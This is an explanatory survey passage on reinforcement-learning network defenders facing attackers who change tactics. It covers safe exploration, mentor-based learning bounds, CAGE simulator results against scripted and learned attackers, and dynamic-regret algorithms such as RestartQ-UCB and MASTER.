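Researchers on safe exploration try to limit the learner to actions where a mistake would be tolerable. The methods Cohen and colleagues list include taking only actions that will probably allow a return to the current state, and taking only actions that will probably lead to states similar to familiar ones. Baumann and colleagues mention other methods that assume there is a state the agent cannot leave, and explore only the part of the MDP from which the agent can recover.

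Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel published an early treatment in 2012. Sharma and colleagues cite it for the requirement that an MDP must be ergodic to be called reversible. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, group it with Bayesian methods that don't ask for help and have no regret bound. A Bayesian method starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible environments, and updates it on the evidence. Without a regret bound, there is no proven limit on how much reward the learner loses by being cautious.

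An attacker may remove the way back to an earlier state after the defender has taken a risk that relies on it. On the single host, where a repair succeeds with probability q = 0.2 at each step, a defender who risks a compromise has a 98.8 per cent chance of recovering within 20 steps. If the attacker cuts q to 0.002 after the defender has taken the risk, the chance falls to 3.9 per cent. Estimates of which states are reachable also go out of date as the environment drifts. To be safe against an adapting attacker, the defender needs a lower limit on q that holds whatever the attacker does. The defender cannot get this limit from past repairs, because they show only how often repairs succeeded against the tactics used at the time.

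Some methods instead give the agent the missing knowledge at the start. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues describe work in which the agent knows exactly which actions are catastrophic, and other work in which it knows one fully safe policy and someone periodically resets the agent. For a network defender, either kind of knowledge would have to cover attacks that do not exist yet.

### Asking someone who knows

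A learner can also ask for help. In Kosoy's model, it can hand any decision to an adviser and observe the action the adviser takes. The adviser must never take an action that lowers the best achievable long-run value, and in every state it must take an optimal action with probability greater than some ε. It can otherwise be mediocre. If every action is safe, for instance, an adviser that chooses at random meets both conditions, and the learner can end up doing much better than its adviser.

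The learner starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, each of which pairs a possible MDP with a possible adviser. It then works in intervals:

1. At the start of an interval, it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and adopts that hypothesis's optimal policy.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe as long as the true hypothesis is on the list, and the learner takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
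3. It updates its beliefs after every observation and permanently deletes any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

With discount factor γ, the planning horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Kosoy proves that regret grows no faster than the horizon to the power 3/4, and the number of delegations no faster than the horizon to the power 1/4. For a horizon of 10,000 steps, these bounds are 1,000 points of regret and 10 delegations, ignoring constant factors.

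The constants are large, and the bound for each individual hypothesis grows with N^(3/2). Even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1, ten hypotheses require a horizon of more than a million steps before the bound rules anything out, and a hundred require more than a trillion.

Kosoy's proof does not cover an attacker who changes tactics, because each hypothesis is a fixed MDP with a fixed adviser. A defender could add an adaptive attacker to the list of hypotheses by including the attacker's rule for adapting in the state, but would need to know that rule in advance. Because the learner deletes hypotheses permanently, an attacker could also behave like a harmless one until the learner has deleted the dangerous hypotheses, and then switch. The learner would keep judging actions safe based on a list that no longer contains the true hypothesis.

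Cohen and colleagues offer a guarantee for a much wider class of environments. Their idealised Bayesian agent, Mentee, lets a mentor choose its exploratory actions, and defers more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring goes to zero. They report that in a simple non-ergodic environment with a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

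Mentee's guarantee covers the same class of environments as the negative theorem, which includes attackers who adapt by a computable rule. However, the guarantee holds only in the limit and does not bound earlier losses. Mentee also relies on the mentor to avoid disaster. If the attacker finds a tactic that the mentor does not understand, an agent that matches the mentor will fail too.

### How many questions it takes

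Plaut, Zhu and Russell avoid Bayesian inference, which often takes too much computation. In their 2024 model, the learner sees an input in each round and either acts or asks a mentor. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of all payoffs is the probability of surviving the whole run. Regret is the mentor's survival probability minus the learner's.

Their first theorem shows that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, worst-case regret approaches 1. The proof divides the inputs into many sections. In each section one action is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky, and knowing which is which in one section reveals nothing about the next. A learner that rarely asks the mentor has to guess in most sections. The small risks accumulate until catastrophe is almost certain, although the mentor would certainly have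 avoided it.

The positive theorem adds the assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough for ordinary online learning. Both theorems assume "local generalization", which means that an action the mentor chose for a similar input is nearly as safe as the one it would choose now. If μ_t(x, y) is the payoff of action y for input x in round t, and m(x) is the mentor's action, then

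| μ_t(x, m(x)) − μ_t(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for some constant L. The learner follows a standard online learning algorithm while the input is close to one for which the mentor chose the action it is about to take, and asks otherwise. Its regret then shrinks towards zero as T grows, while the share of rounds in which it asks also goes to zero.

The 2025 paper extends the method to MDPs with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. Here regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the learner's when each follows its own path from the same start, so a learner that falls into a trap the mentor would have avoided keeps accumulating regret. Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the number of questions both grow no faster than T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to constant and logarithmic factors, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The corresponding 2024 bound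 on questions was T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

These exponents are close to 1 unless n is small. The table gives the size of the two terms for a million steps, without constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions n | Questions, 2024 bound | Questions, 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | about 32,000 |
| 3 | about 373,000 | about 178,000 |
| 10 | about 720,000 | about 534,000 |

Describing a computer network normally takes far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues call the 2025 bounds "only barely sublinear" for large n and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that an initial set of recorded data could considerably reduce the number of questions.

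The two theorems differ in how much freedom they allow an attacker. In the 2024 model, inputs and payoffs can depend on the whole history, so an attacker can respond to the defender's behaviour by changing what the defender sees. But the mentor's policy stays fixed, and local generalization limits how much the payoffs can change. In the 2025 model, the transition probabilities are also fixed from the start, so the theorem doesn't cover an attacker who changes tactics unless the state already describes those changes.

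An attacker would try to break the assumption of local generalization by making a harmful action look familiar. Suppose the mentor has said that a night-time login from the accounts department is harmless, and the attacker then steals an accountant's password. The attacker's login looks almost identical to the earlier one, so the learner does not ask the mentor, but the right action is now different. A richer description of the state might separate the two logins. The 2025 algorithm relies on exact distances between states in such a description, and Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has yet built.

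Low regret also gives little assurance if the mentor can no longer keep up with the attacker. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues point out that regret trivially approaches zero if the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches zero. They argue that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to abandon the application if no such mentor exists.

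### Changing what the learner maximises

Some non-ergodic problems have no traps and call for a different objective. In the coin game described earlier, a gambler's expected wealth grows while the typical gambler's wealth shrinks. An ergodicity transformation replaces the return R with a function h(R) whose increments have the same average over time as across many runs, and the learner then maximises the expected increment. In the coin game h is the logarithm. If the gambler bets a fraction α of their wealth each round, the expected increment is

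½ · log(1 + 0.5α) + ½ · log(1 − 0.4α).

This is highest at α = 0.25, where wealth typically grows by about 0.6 per cent per round.

Baumann and colleagues describe a method that learns h from recorded returns. They report that PPO, a standard algorithm, found a winning strategy when used with this method. Another method adds an estimate of the long-run growth rate to the usual objective. A third makes the learner face the same choice many times within a training episode, so that the consequences accumulate. All three improved results on the coin game, but researchers have so far applied them only to relatively simple environments.

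Such objectives suit losses that compound, such as those from a worm that destroys a fixed share of a firm's remaining machines in each outbreak. They do not help with every trap. The delivery robot, for example, keeps the points it has already earned, so destruction never takes its total to zero and the logarithm does not penalise destruction heavily. Changing the objective also does not reveal where an unknown trap lies.

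A transformation learned from past returns fits the process that produced them, so it no longer fits once an attacker changes how losses accumulate. Baumann and colleagues list other learning agents among the causes of non-ergodic rewards, because the same policy can earn different rewards as those agents adapt.

### Building a way back

Backups change the environment instead of the learner. The reset model of Sharma and colleagues can describe them. In that model, the next state is a fresh start with probability ε. Suppose the attacker has made ordinary repair of the single host impossible, but a separate system restores it from a clean copy with probability ε = 0.1 per step. The host is then compromised about 8 per cent of the time instead of permanently. With ε = 0.01, it is compromised about half the time.

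This protection can still work against an attacker who adapts. If the attacker cannot push the probability of a restore below ε in any step, the expected wait for a clean start is at most 1/ε steps, regardless of the attacker's tactics or how often they change. The argument does not require a stationary environment, a finite list of hypotheses or a well-informed mentor.

It requires that the attacker can neither reach the backup system nor contaminate the copies. An attacker with access to the backups can set ε to zero. One who cannot delete them can sometimes wait until every copy contains the foothold. If the defender keeps copies for 30 days and the foothold is 31 days old, every restore brings it back.

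Restoring a machine also does not erase what the attacker has learned about the network and the defender's habits. In the enlarged state (s, μ), where μ is the attacker's policy, restoring from a backup returns s to clean but leaves μ unchanged. A simulator that resets the attacker along with the network therefore trains the defender with a more complete recovery than any backup can provide on a live network.

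## How much do trained defenders lose when the attacker changes tactics?

Researchers have mainly used simulated networks to measure how much trained defenders lose when the attacker changes tactics. One of the most popular of these networks is CAGE 2, from the second round of a public competition called the Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation.

### The CAGE 2 network and its scripted attackers

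*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the task, which takes place on a network of 13 hosts in three subnets: one for ordinary users, one for the servers that support them, and one for operations, which contains the critical server. The attacker starts every episode in control of one user machine, and the defender cannot evict it from there. From that machine, the attacker must move through the subnets to the critical server, where it can disrupt the whole operation.

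At each step the defender picks one of 145 actions. It can inspect machines, set up decoy services that waste the attacker's time, remove an intruder who does not yet have full control of a machine, or restore a machine to a clean state. A perfect score is zero, and at each step the defender loses 0.1 points for every ordinary host the attacker fully controls (apart from the first), 1 for every server the attacker fully controls, 1 for restoring a machine, and 10 if the attacker disrupts the critical server.

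The competition used two scripted attackers. B-line starts with the layout of the network and takes the shortest route to the critical server. Meander starts without it and tries to take over every host in one subnet before moving to the next. A third script does nothing, to test whether the defender can recognise when there is no attack.

According to the organisers' baseline scores, reproduced in *Beyond CAGE* by Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022), whose entry took second place, a defender that does nothing for 100 steps loses 1,134 points to the B-line attack script and 972 to the Meander script. The winning entry, from Cardiff University, lost about 14 and 17. It had one specialist policy for each script and a selector that identified which script was attacking. Kiely and colleagues found that entries of this type did best in most trials.

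Such a design depends on a short, known list of attackers. In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, King, Bowman and Huang (2025) slowed both scripts by making them rest at random on half of their turns. The winner's score fell by up to 1,982 per cent, although the attackers were now weaker. The winner's selector chose the B-line specialist when it faced the slowed Meander. Wolk and colleagues also found that their own entries did worse overall against an unfamiliar attacker that was less efficient than the scripts.

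King and colleagues' own defender, which represents the network as a graph of connected hosts, did not have this problem. Its losses to the slow B-line fell by half, and its score against the slow Meander stayed about the same or improved slightly.

### How common is the fixed attacker?

In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed how researchers apply deep reinforcement learning to security. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to represent policies or values. Their searches found 1,603 papers, and they kept the 363 that appeared at a leading venue or had more than ten citations a year from a reputable publisher. Of these, 66 from 2018 to 2025 applied deep reinforcement learning directly to a security problem as their main contribution and met the language and length requirements.

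Two reviewers independently scored every paper on 11 methodological pitfalls, marking each as present, partly present or absent. They agreed 81.5 per cent of the time and settled the rest by discussion, giving the paper the benefit of the doubt if the evidence was ambiguous. They judged that 23 papers (34.9 per cent) failed to handle the non-stationarity of their task and that 13 (19.7 per cent) partly handled it. The most common omission was the behaviour of other actors. For instance, a paper on network defence might assume a fixed attacker.

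The other 30 papers either handled non-stationarity adequately or studied a task without any, so the review does not show how many succeeded. Its percentages also describe security research in general. Only 7 of the 66 papers are about autonomous network defence, while 15 are about disguising malicious inputs and 15 are about detecting intrusions. McFadden and colleagues excluded multi-agent reinforcement learning and purely game-theoretic work, which probably includes most of the research on attackers who respond to the defender.

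### Training on one script and testing on the other

The same researchers measured the effect of a fixed attacker in MiniCAGE. According to *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), MiniCAGE removes bugs from CAGE 2 and runs faster, but keeps the same network topology, dynamics and attacker behaviour. The researchers trained defenders with PPO against B-line, Meander or a mixture of the two, then tested each defender against all three. The table gives average scores, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

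| Trained on | Tested on B-line | Tested on Meander | Tested on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 (−20.9 to −17.2) | −104.1 (−120.7 to −87.6) | −61.4 (−70.5 to −52.3) |
| Meander | −79.0 (−97.2 to −60.9) | −61.0 (−74.7 to −47.3) | −70.2 (−83.5 to −56.9) |
| Mixture | −40.2 (−47.1 to −33.4) | −79.2 (−86.5 to −71.9) | −60.2 (−65.8 to −54.7) |

A defender trained against B-line loses more than five times as many points to Meander as to B-line. Part of that increase is because Meander is harder for these defenders, and even the defender trained against Meander loses 61 points to it. When both defenders face the same attacker, the one trained against the other attacker loses more, by about 43 points against Meander and 60 against B-line.

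McFadden and colleagues conclude that training on the mixture reduces the damage, and that the resulting defender beats the specialists on both the mixed test and the unfamiliar script. The results on the unfamiliar script support this conclusion. Against Meander, the mixed defender scores −79.2, compared with −104.1 for the B-line specialist. Against B-line, it scores −40.2, compared with −79.0 for the Meander specialist.

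The mixed test does not support them. The mixed defender scores −60.2 and the B-line specialist −61.4, and the mixed defender's interval lies entirely inside the specialist's. The mixed defender also has a worse average than each specialist against that specialist's own attacker. It loses about twice as much to B-line as the B-line specialist does, and 18 points more to Meander than the Meander specialist does, although the Meander intervals overlap slightly.

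Whether mixed training helps therefore depends on how often each script appears. If we take the averages at face value, the mixed defender is the best of the three only if Meander makes up between about 46 and 68 per cent of attacks. If the attacker knows the defender and chooses the script that hurts it more, the mixed defender scores −79.2 and the Meander specialist −79.0, so mixed training is no better than training on Meander alone.

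These defenders may not have learned very well. Wolk and colleagues trained a carefully tuned PPO defender on an even mixture of the CAGE 2 scripts, and over 100 steps it lost only 17 points to B-line and 23 to Meander. King and colleagues found that a defender trained on both scripts did slightly better against Meander than one trained on Meander alone. If the MiniCAGE episodes were equally long, most of the mixed defender's losses came from poor training, not from preparing for two attackers.

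### Why two scripts are a weak test of adaptation

Even a large gain from mixed training would be little evidence of how well a defender handles attackers who adapt, because B-line and Meander follow fixed rules and never revise them in response to the defender's behavior. If a coin toss selects the script at the start of each episode, the defender faces a single unchanging problem in which it doesn't know which of the two scripts is running. The selector in the winning CAGE 2 entry relies on there being only two scripts.

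The defender does not adapt during the test either, because its training has ended. The scores therefore measure how well a fixed policy generalises to another attacker. To measure adaptation, a test would need to keep training the defender, switch the attacker partway through and count the points lost before the defender recovered. An adaptive attacker could also respond to that recovery.

The scripts are also predictable enough to make a defender look better than it is. Wolk and colleagues trained a comparison defender that received no false alarms, missed no intrusions and was told which script it faced. Over 100 steps against B-line, it lost about 15 points, while two of their ordinary entries, working from unreliable alerts, lost about 12. They suggest that B-line's fixed path makes it easy to predict, so accurate alerts matter less. Defenders would lose that advantage against an attacker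 that varied its route.

### Measuring a defender by its worst attacker

Exploitability avoids the choice of a test script by considering every possible attacker. Let V(π, ν) be the expected return of a defender with policy π against an attacker with policy ν. The minimax value, which is the most that a defender can guarantee, is

V\* = max over π of min over ν of V(π, ν).

The exploitability of π is how far its own guarantee falls short of this:

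exploitability(π) = V\* − min over ν of V(π, ν).

In the two-server game, V\* is −0.5 per day, which the defender can guarantee by tossing a fair coin to choose which server to guard. A defender that guards server A with probability 0.8 loses 0.8 per day to an attacker that always hits B, so its exploitability is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

The minimum over ν is hard to find in a large simulator. A common substitute is to freeze the defender and train a fresh attacker against it. Ordinary reinforcement learning works against a frozen defender, but training may still stop at an attacker ν̂ that is not a best response. Because the minimum over all attackers cannot exceed the value for one of them,

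V\* − V(π, ν̂) ≤ exploitability(π).

The trained attacker gives only a lower bound on the defender's exploitability. Suppose the attacker in the two-server game stops training when it hits B on 90 per cent of days. The defender loses 0.74 per day, and its exploitability appears to be 0.24. If the attacker learns nothing useful and hits each server half the time, the defender loses 0.5 and appears impossible to exploit. Heavy damage from a trained attacker is therefore evidence against a defender, but the attacker may do little damage just because it is bad at attacking.

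For a network as complex as CAGE 2, V\* is normally unknown too, so even the lower bound can't be computed. The researcher can report only V(π, ν̂), which is an upper bound on what the defender can guarantee. Even a perfect minimax defender may score higher against a weak script than against its best-responding attacker, and no training could remove that difference. The gap between V(π, ν̂) and the defender's score against a script is therefore not a measure of its exploitability.

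### Replacing the scripts with generated attackers

In *TRIDENT*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) trained attackers against five frozen defenders. Their system uses language models to write the attacker's policy as a computer program. One component summarises records of earlier simulated attacks, a second proposes a strategy, and a third turns the strategy into code. The researchers then ran the program against the defender in a simulator and used the results to train the second component, a fairly small model with 7 billion parameters. They penalised programs that tried to read information the simulator hides from the attacker.

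Four of the defenders protect CAGE 4, a later and larger network where five agents each guard one part. They are a version of King and colleagues' graph-based defender, two hierarchical teams (HMARL3 and HMARL4), and a team whose members learn separately (MARL). The fifth works alone in CyberWheel, a simulator with 15 hosts, and earns rewards for luring the attacker to decoys. For comparison, the researchers trained a conventional PPO attacker against each defender. The table shows the defenders' average returns, which are not comparable between the two simulators.

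| Defender | Scripted attacker | PPO attacker | Trident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based (CAGE 4) | −202 | −311 | −2,084 |
| HMARL3 (CAGE 4) | −133 | −272 | −850 |
| HMARL4 (CAGE 4) | −941 | −315 | −2,242 |
| MARL (CAGE 4) | −171 | −262 | −1,717 |
| PPO defender (CyberWheel) | 4,575 | −66 | 36 |

Masukawa and colleagues report that returns in CAGE 4 deteriorated by an average of 628 per cent. This average depends heavily on how well each defender did against the scripted attacker. HMARL4's return deteriorated by only 138 per cent, the smallest figure of the four, because it was already losing 941 points. It then lost another 1,301 points, while HMARL3 lost another 717, a deterioration of 541 per cent.

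The graph-based defender lost the most, in both points and percentage terms. This approach, from King and colleagues, had performed well against slowed-down scripts on CAGE 2, so its success against variations of a familiar script was a poor predictor of how it would perform against an attacker trained to beat it.

A trained attacker gives only a lower bound on the damage an attacker could do. Against HMARL4, the PPO attacker did much less damage than the script, even after practising for 4 million simulated steps. A researcher who used only this attacker would have concluded that HMARL4 was safer than it is. Trident is not a best response in every case either, because the PPO attacker did more damage on average in CyberWheel. Trident's training also rewards events in the attack records rather than the defender's losses directly, and on CAGE 4 those events correlate strongly but imperfectly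 with the losses.

Some of the damage did not require learning about a particular defender. Without any training, the same language model worsened the CAGE 4 returns by 183 per cent on average in the runs where its programs worked. It caused about two thirds as much damage as the trained version against HMARL3, but only about a sixth as much against the graph-based defender.

The defenders were frozen while Trident learned, so they could not adapt to any of this. The results therefore cover only one round of adaptation, by the attacker. They do not show how a defender would do if it kept learning, or if its owner had retrained it against learned attackers.

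### What the simulators leave out

In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) report the conclusions of a November 2025 workshop where 25 specialists from universities, industry and government discussed simulators for network defence. They warn that defenders trained only on fixed attackers will probably fail to transfer to real networks, and recommend attackers that act partly at random, switch strategies and adapt. Simulators also need realistic ordinary users, they say, because a defender may otherwise learn to stop attacks in ways that also block legitimate work.

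Many simulators also make the attacker and defender take turns, whereas on a real network they act at the same time and their actions take different amounts of time. McFadden and colleagues tested the effect of turn order in MiniCAGE. A defender that had always moved first in training scored −17.2 under the same order and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. A defender trained with the attacker moving first lost only about five points when the order changed. Part of what a defender learns can therefore depend on the simulator's turn order.

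Simulators may also give the defender information that real monitoring tools cannot reliably provide, such as a direct indication that a host is compromised. Hicks and colleagues call these "magic" observations. A simulator can also leave out information that a human operator would have, if it reduces each host to a few bits.

Permanent damage is largely missing from CAGE 2. Restoring a machine removes the attacker from it, unless it is the machine where the episode began, and every episode resets after at most 100 steps. The simulator has no stolen designs or contaminated backups, so the losses measured there do not include losses from traps. Hicks and colleagues point out that some real intruders gain access months or years before they strike, which a short episode cannot represent.

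The scores are also hard to translate into harm. The B-line specialist loses 85 more points against Meander than against B-line. That could mean eight or nine disruptions of the critical server, or one server left compromised for 85 steps. For most firms, these are very different events. Hicks and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting which hosts attackers reach, how often, and by what kind of attack.

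Running the same experiments on live machines would be slow and risky. Wolk and colleagues note that training with real attacks on a production network can seriously disrupt it. They cite an experiment on a small network of virtual machines where one full episode took 20 to 30 minutes. At that speed, a million episodes run one after another would take 38 to 57 years. Hicks and colleagues describe a British programme that had some success moving a defender from a simulator to a real system, but only after considerable engineering work. Getting a defender to run on real machines is also a separate problem from keeping out an attacker who adapts.

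Losses on a live network could be larger or smaller than in simulation. Real attackers can use methods that no simulator includes, which would make the losses larger. But the losses could also be smaller, because each of Trident's CAGE 4 attackers had 2,400 practice episodes against an unchanging defender. Real intruders could practise that much only if they had a copy of the defender or a good imitation, since thousands of failed attempts on the live network would probably attract attention.

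## Can a defender keep up if the environment changes only by a limited amount?

The defenders in those simulations had stopped learning before the attacker changed tactics. A defender that keeps learning can recover from a change if the next one does not come too soon. If the total amount of change is capped, there is a proven limit on how much such a defender can lose, and the loss per step shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. These results assume that the attacker stays under the cap, and most also assume that the changes do not depend on what the defender does.

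### Measuring loss and change

Dynamic regret is the shortfall against a comparator that uses the best policy for each moment's environment. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, define it for M episodes of H steps each, or T = MH steps in all:

dynamic regret = Σ_m [ V\*_m(s_m) − V^π_m(s_m) ].

Here s_m is the starting state of episode m, V\*_m is the best value any policy can achieve in that episode's environment, and V^π_m is the value of the learner's policy. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, study a single run without resets. They sum ρ\*_t − r_t over time, where r_t is the learner's expected reward at time t and ρ\*_t is the best long-run average reward possible if the environment stayed forever as it is at time t.

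Dynamic regret is a demanding standard. Suppose the attacker in the two-server game changes servers every 100 days. A defender who picks a server each day by tossing a fair coin loses 0.5 points per day on average, which is no worse than always guarding the same server. But the comparator always guards the right server and loses nothing, so the defender's dynamic regret averages 0.5 points per day.

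The variation budget Δ caps the total change in rewards and transition probabilities:

Σ_m Σ_h max_{s,a} | r_h^{m+1}(s, a) − r_h^m(s, a) | + Σ_m Σ_h max_{s,a} Σ_{s′} | P_h^{m+1}(s′ | s, a) − P_h^m(s′ | s, a) | ≤ Δ.

For a continuing run, the sums compare each time step with the next. If the phisher on the small network starts sending an email every hour, the hourly foothold risk rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and the chance of staying clean falls from 0.9 to 0.8. These two changes of 0.1 use 0.2 of the budget, whether they happen overnight or over a year. Switching back and forth every 100 hours for a million hours uses about 2,000. An attacker who tosses the same coin every hour to decide whether to send an email uses none, because the probabilities never change.

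The budget Δ counts all changes, including those that don't affect which policy is best. Restoring at the first foothold is the best policy under both of the phisher's tactics, so a defender who already does this has almost no dynamic regret, even though Δ is 2,000. Results based on Δ describe the worst case for that amount of change.

### How to forget old data

Algorithms for changing environments discard old data in one of three ways:

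- **Restarting:** divide the run into blocks of W steps, and at the start of each block erase everything and run an ordinary learning algorithm from scratch.
- **Sliding window:** learn continuously, but base every estimate on the last W steps only.
- **Change detection:** keep all the data until a statistical test shows that the environment has changed, then erase them.

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, use a detector called the generalized likelihood ratio test. It takes a record of n observations, such as whether each clean hour ended in a foothold, and tries every point at which one could split the record in two. For a split after observation k, it computes

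G_k = k · kl(m₁, m) + (n − k) · kl(m₂, m),

where m₁ and m₂ are the averages before and after the split and m is the overall average. The function kl, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the overall average fits each part. If any G_k reaches log(n^{3/2}/δ), the learner restarts. A smaller δ means fewer false alarms, and the experiments used δ = 1/√T.

Suppose the defender has a record of 1,000 clean hours at a foothold risk of 0.1, and T is a million. If the attacker obtains the stolen password, which raises the risk to 0.8, the test detects the change after about 14 more clean hours. If the risk doubles to 0.2, detection takes about 800 clean hours. Both figures assume that the observed frequencies match the probabilities. As a rule of thumb, a change half as large takes four times as many observations to detect.

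### The best block length

A learner that restarts from scratch after every block of W steps is the simplest illustration of how the amount of change limits performance. In a stationary environment, a good algorithm's regret over W steps is of order √W. A run of T steps contains T/W blocks, so the total regret from learning is about (T/W) · √W = T/√W. Longer blocks reduce this regret because the learner restarts less often.

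Longer blocks also contain older data. If the environment changes by Δ_i during block i, the learner's estimates may be wrong by about Δ_i, which costs up to WΔ_i over the block. Adding up the blocks gives WΔ. The total regret is therefore of order

T/√W + WΔ.

The two terms are equal when W = (T/Δ)^{2/3}, and regret is then of order Δ^{1/3} T^{2/3}, or (Δ/T)^{1/3} per step. The table shows the result for a million steps with rewards between 0 and 1, ignoring constants.

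| Total change Δ | Block length W | Regret per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 2,150 | about 0.02 |
| 10,000 | about 22 | about 0.2 |
| 100,000 | about 5 | about 0.5 |

Because of the cube root, halving the loss per step requires an environment that changes one-eighth as much. If Δ grows in proportion to T, as it does when an attacker keeps changing tactics at a steady rate, (Δ/T)^{1/3} stays constant, so running for longer does not help and the bound no longer guarantees that the learner will catch up with the comparator.

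No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Suppose the best action changes at random at the start of every block of W steps, and is better than the others by only about 1/√W. Telling the actions apart takes about W observations, so any learner loses a fixed share of that advantage per step on average, or about T/√W over T steps. The T/W changes each use about 1/√W of the budget Δ, so Δ is about T/W^{3/2}. Solving for W gives (T/Δ)^{2/3} again, so the loss is of order Δ^{1/3} T^{2/3}.

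For episodic MDPs with S states and A actions, Mao and colleagues prove a lower bound of order S^{1/3} A^{1/3} Δ^{1/3} H^{2/3} T^{2/3}. Their own algorithm, RestartQ-UCB, has the same bound except that it contains H instead of H^{2/3}, a difference of less than a factor of five for episodes of 100 steps. It is a form of Q-learning that works as follows:

1. Divide the episodes into epochs. The number of epochs grows in proportion to Δ^{2/3} T^{1/3}, as in the derivation above.
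2. At the start of each epoch, erase all counts and set every Q-value to the highest possible return.
3. In each state, take the action with the highest Q-value. Untried actions keep their high values, so the learner gets round to trying them.
4. Group the visits to each combination of state, action and step into stages, each slightly longer than the last. At the end of a stage, recompute the Q-value from that stage's samples plus a bonus for uncertainty, and keep the result if it is lower than the old value.

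The bound is as loose as UCRL2's. CAGE 2's 145 actions and 100-step episodes multiply the figures in the table by more than 500, even without counting the states. The resulting bound is far above the largest possible loss, even with Δ = 10.

If the attacker makes a few large changes, it is better to count them than to add up their sizes. Let L be the number of stretches in which nothing changes. A learner that restarted exactly at each change would lose about √(T/L) per stretch, or √(LT) in total. For L = 100 and T = 1,000,000, this is 0.01 per step. According to *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021), methods with a fixed restart period, window or discount factor lose L^{1/3} T^{2/3} at best, or nearly 0.05 per step in this example. This is the main theoretical reason to detect changes instead of forgetting old data on a schedule.

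### When pooled data hide the way back

Any window long enough to learn from may contain data from several different environments, and their average can look like an environment where recovery is impossible. Suppose a defender has two methods of cleaning a compromised host, and the attacker can sabotage only one at a time. The defender tries method A once an hour for 500 hours while the attacker sabotages A. The defender then tries B for another 500 hours, and the attacker switches to sabotaging B. The record shows 500 failures for each method, which suggests that nothing can clean the host. Yet in every hour, the method the defender wasn't using would have worked at once.

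Cheung and colleagues prove that this can happen even with very little change. Their example has two states and two actions in each. One action keeps the learner in its current state and the other moves it to the other state, and the two actions swap roles three times in a window of W steps. At every moment, the MDP is communicating and has a diameter of 1. But a learner that changes its policy at the wrong times almost never crosses, and the MDP it estimates has a diameter proportional to W. With W = 1,000, it estimates the chance of crossing at no more than 1 in 251, so the estimated diameter is 251 steps.

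UCRL2's optimism about plausible MDPs does not solve this. A longer version of the paper, *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2019), explains that the learner has tried each action about W/4 times, so the set of plausible MDPs is narrow. Even the most favourable one has a diameter of order √(W/log W) or more. Collecting more data in the same way narrows the set further around the wrong answer.

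Their remedy is to widen the set. If e is the usual allowance for sampling error, the learner accepts any transition distribution within a distance of e + η from its estimate, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities. In the example with two cleaning methods, η = 0.1 makes a success rate of at least 5 per cent plausible for each method despite 500 failures, so an optimistic learner will keep trying to clean the host.

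The proof considers the moment when the learner chooses a new policy. If the current transition probabilities lie in the widened set, the set contains an MDP whose diameter is no larger than D_max, the largest diameter at any moment, and the usual argument for UCRL2 goes through. If they lie outside it, they must have changed by more than η within the window, and the budget allows that only a limited number of times. Widening costs up to about η · D_max per step, because the learner now also considers MDPs that are too good to be true. With the best choice of W and η, regret is of order

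D_max · Δ^{1/4} T^{3/4},

multiplied by S^{2/3} A^{1/2}. For a million steps and Δ = 10, Δ^{1/4} T^{3/4} comes to about 0.06 per step. Multiplying by the small network's diameter of 15 hours gives about 0.84, close to total loss before one counts states and actions.

Widening helps with states that only seem unreachable. If the attacker destroys every way back, even briefly, D_max is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. RestartQ-UCB never estimates transition probabilities, so it avoids the error that widening corrects, but its analysis relies on episodes that reset.

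### Working without a known budget

The best W depends on Δ, which a defender can hardly know in advance. Mao et al. and Cheung et al. both use a second learning algorithm that tries different settings for the first and favours those that have produced the most reward. In Mao et al.'s algorithm, this adds a term of order T^{3/4} to the regret, or about 0.03 per step after a million steps, ignoring episode length.

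Wei and Luo try to avoid this drawback with MASTER, a procedure that can use many existing learning algorithms as its base algorithm. MASTER divides time into blocks whose lengths are powers of two. At the start of each block, it randomly schedules fresh copies of the base algorithm, some to run briefly and others for longer. At each step, the shortest scheduled copy chooses the action and learns from the result while the others pause. Fresh copies help because they try every action, while a copy that has run for a long time seldom tries actions that used to be poor and may miss an improvement in one of them.

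Every copy also produces an optimistic estimate of the best achievable reward, and MASTER restarts if either of two tests fails:

- **Test 1:** a copy has just finished and earned much more on average than the lowest optimistic estimate so far. Something has improved.
- **Test 2:** rewards since the start of the block have fallen far short of the optimistic estimates. Something has got worse.

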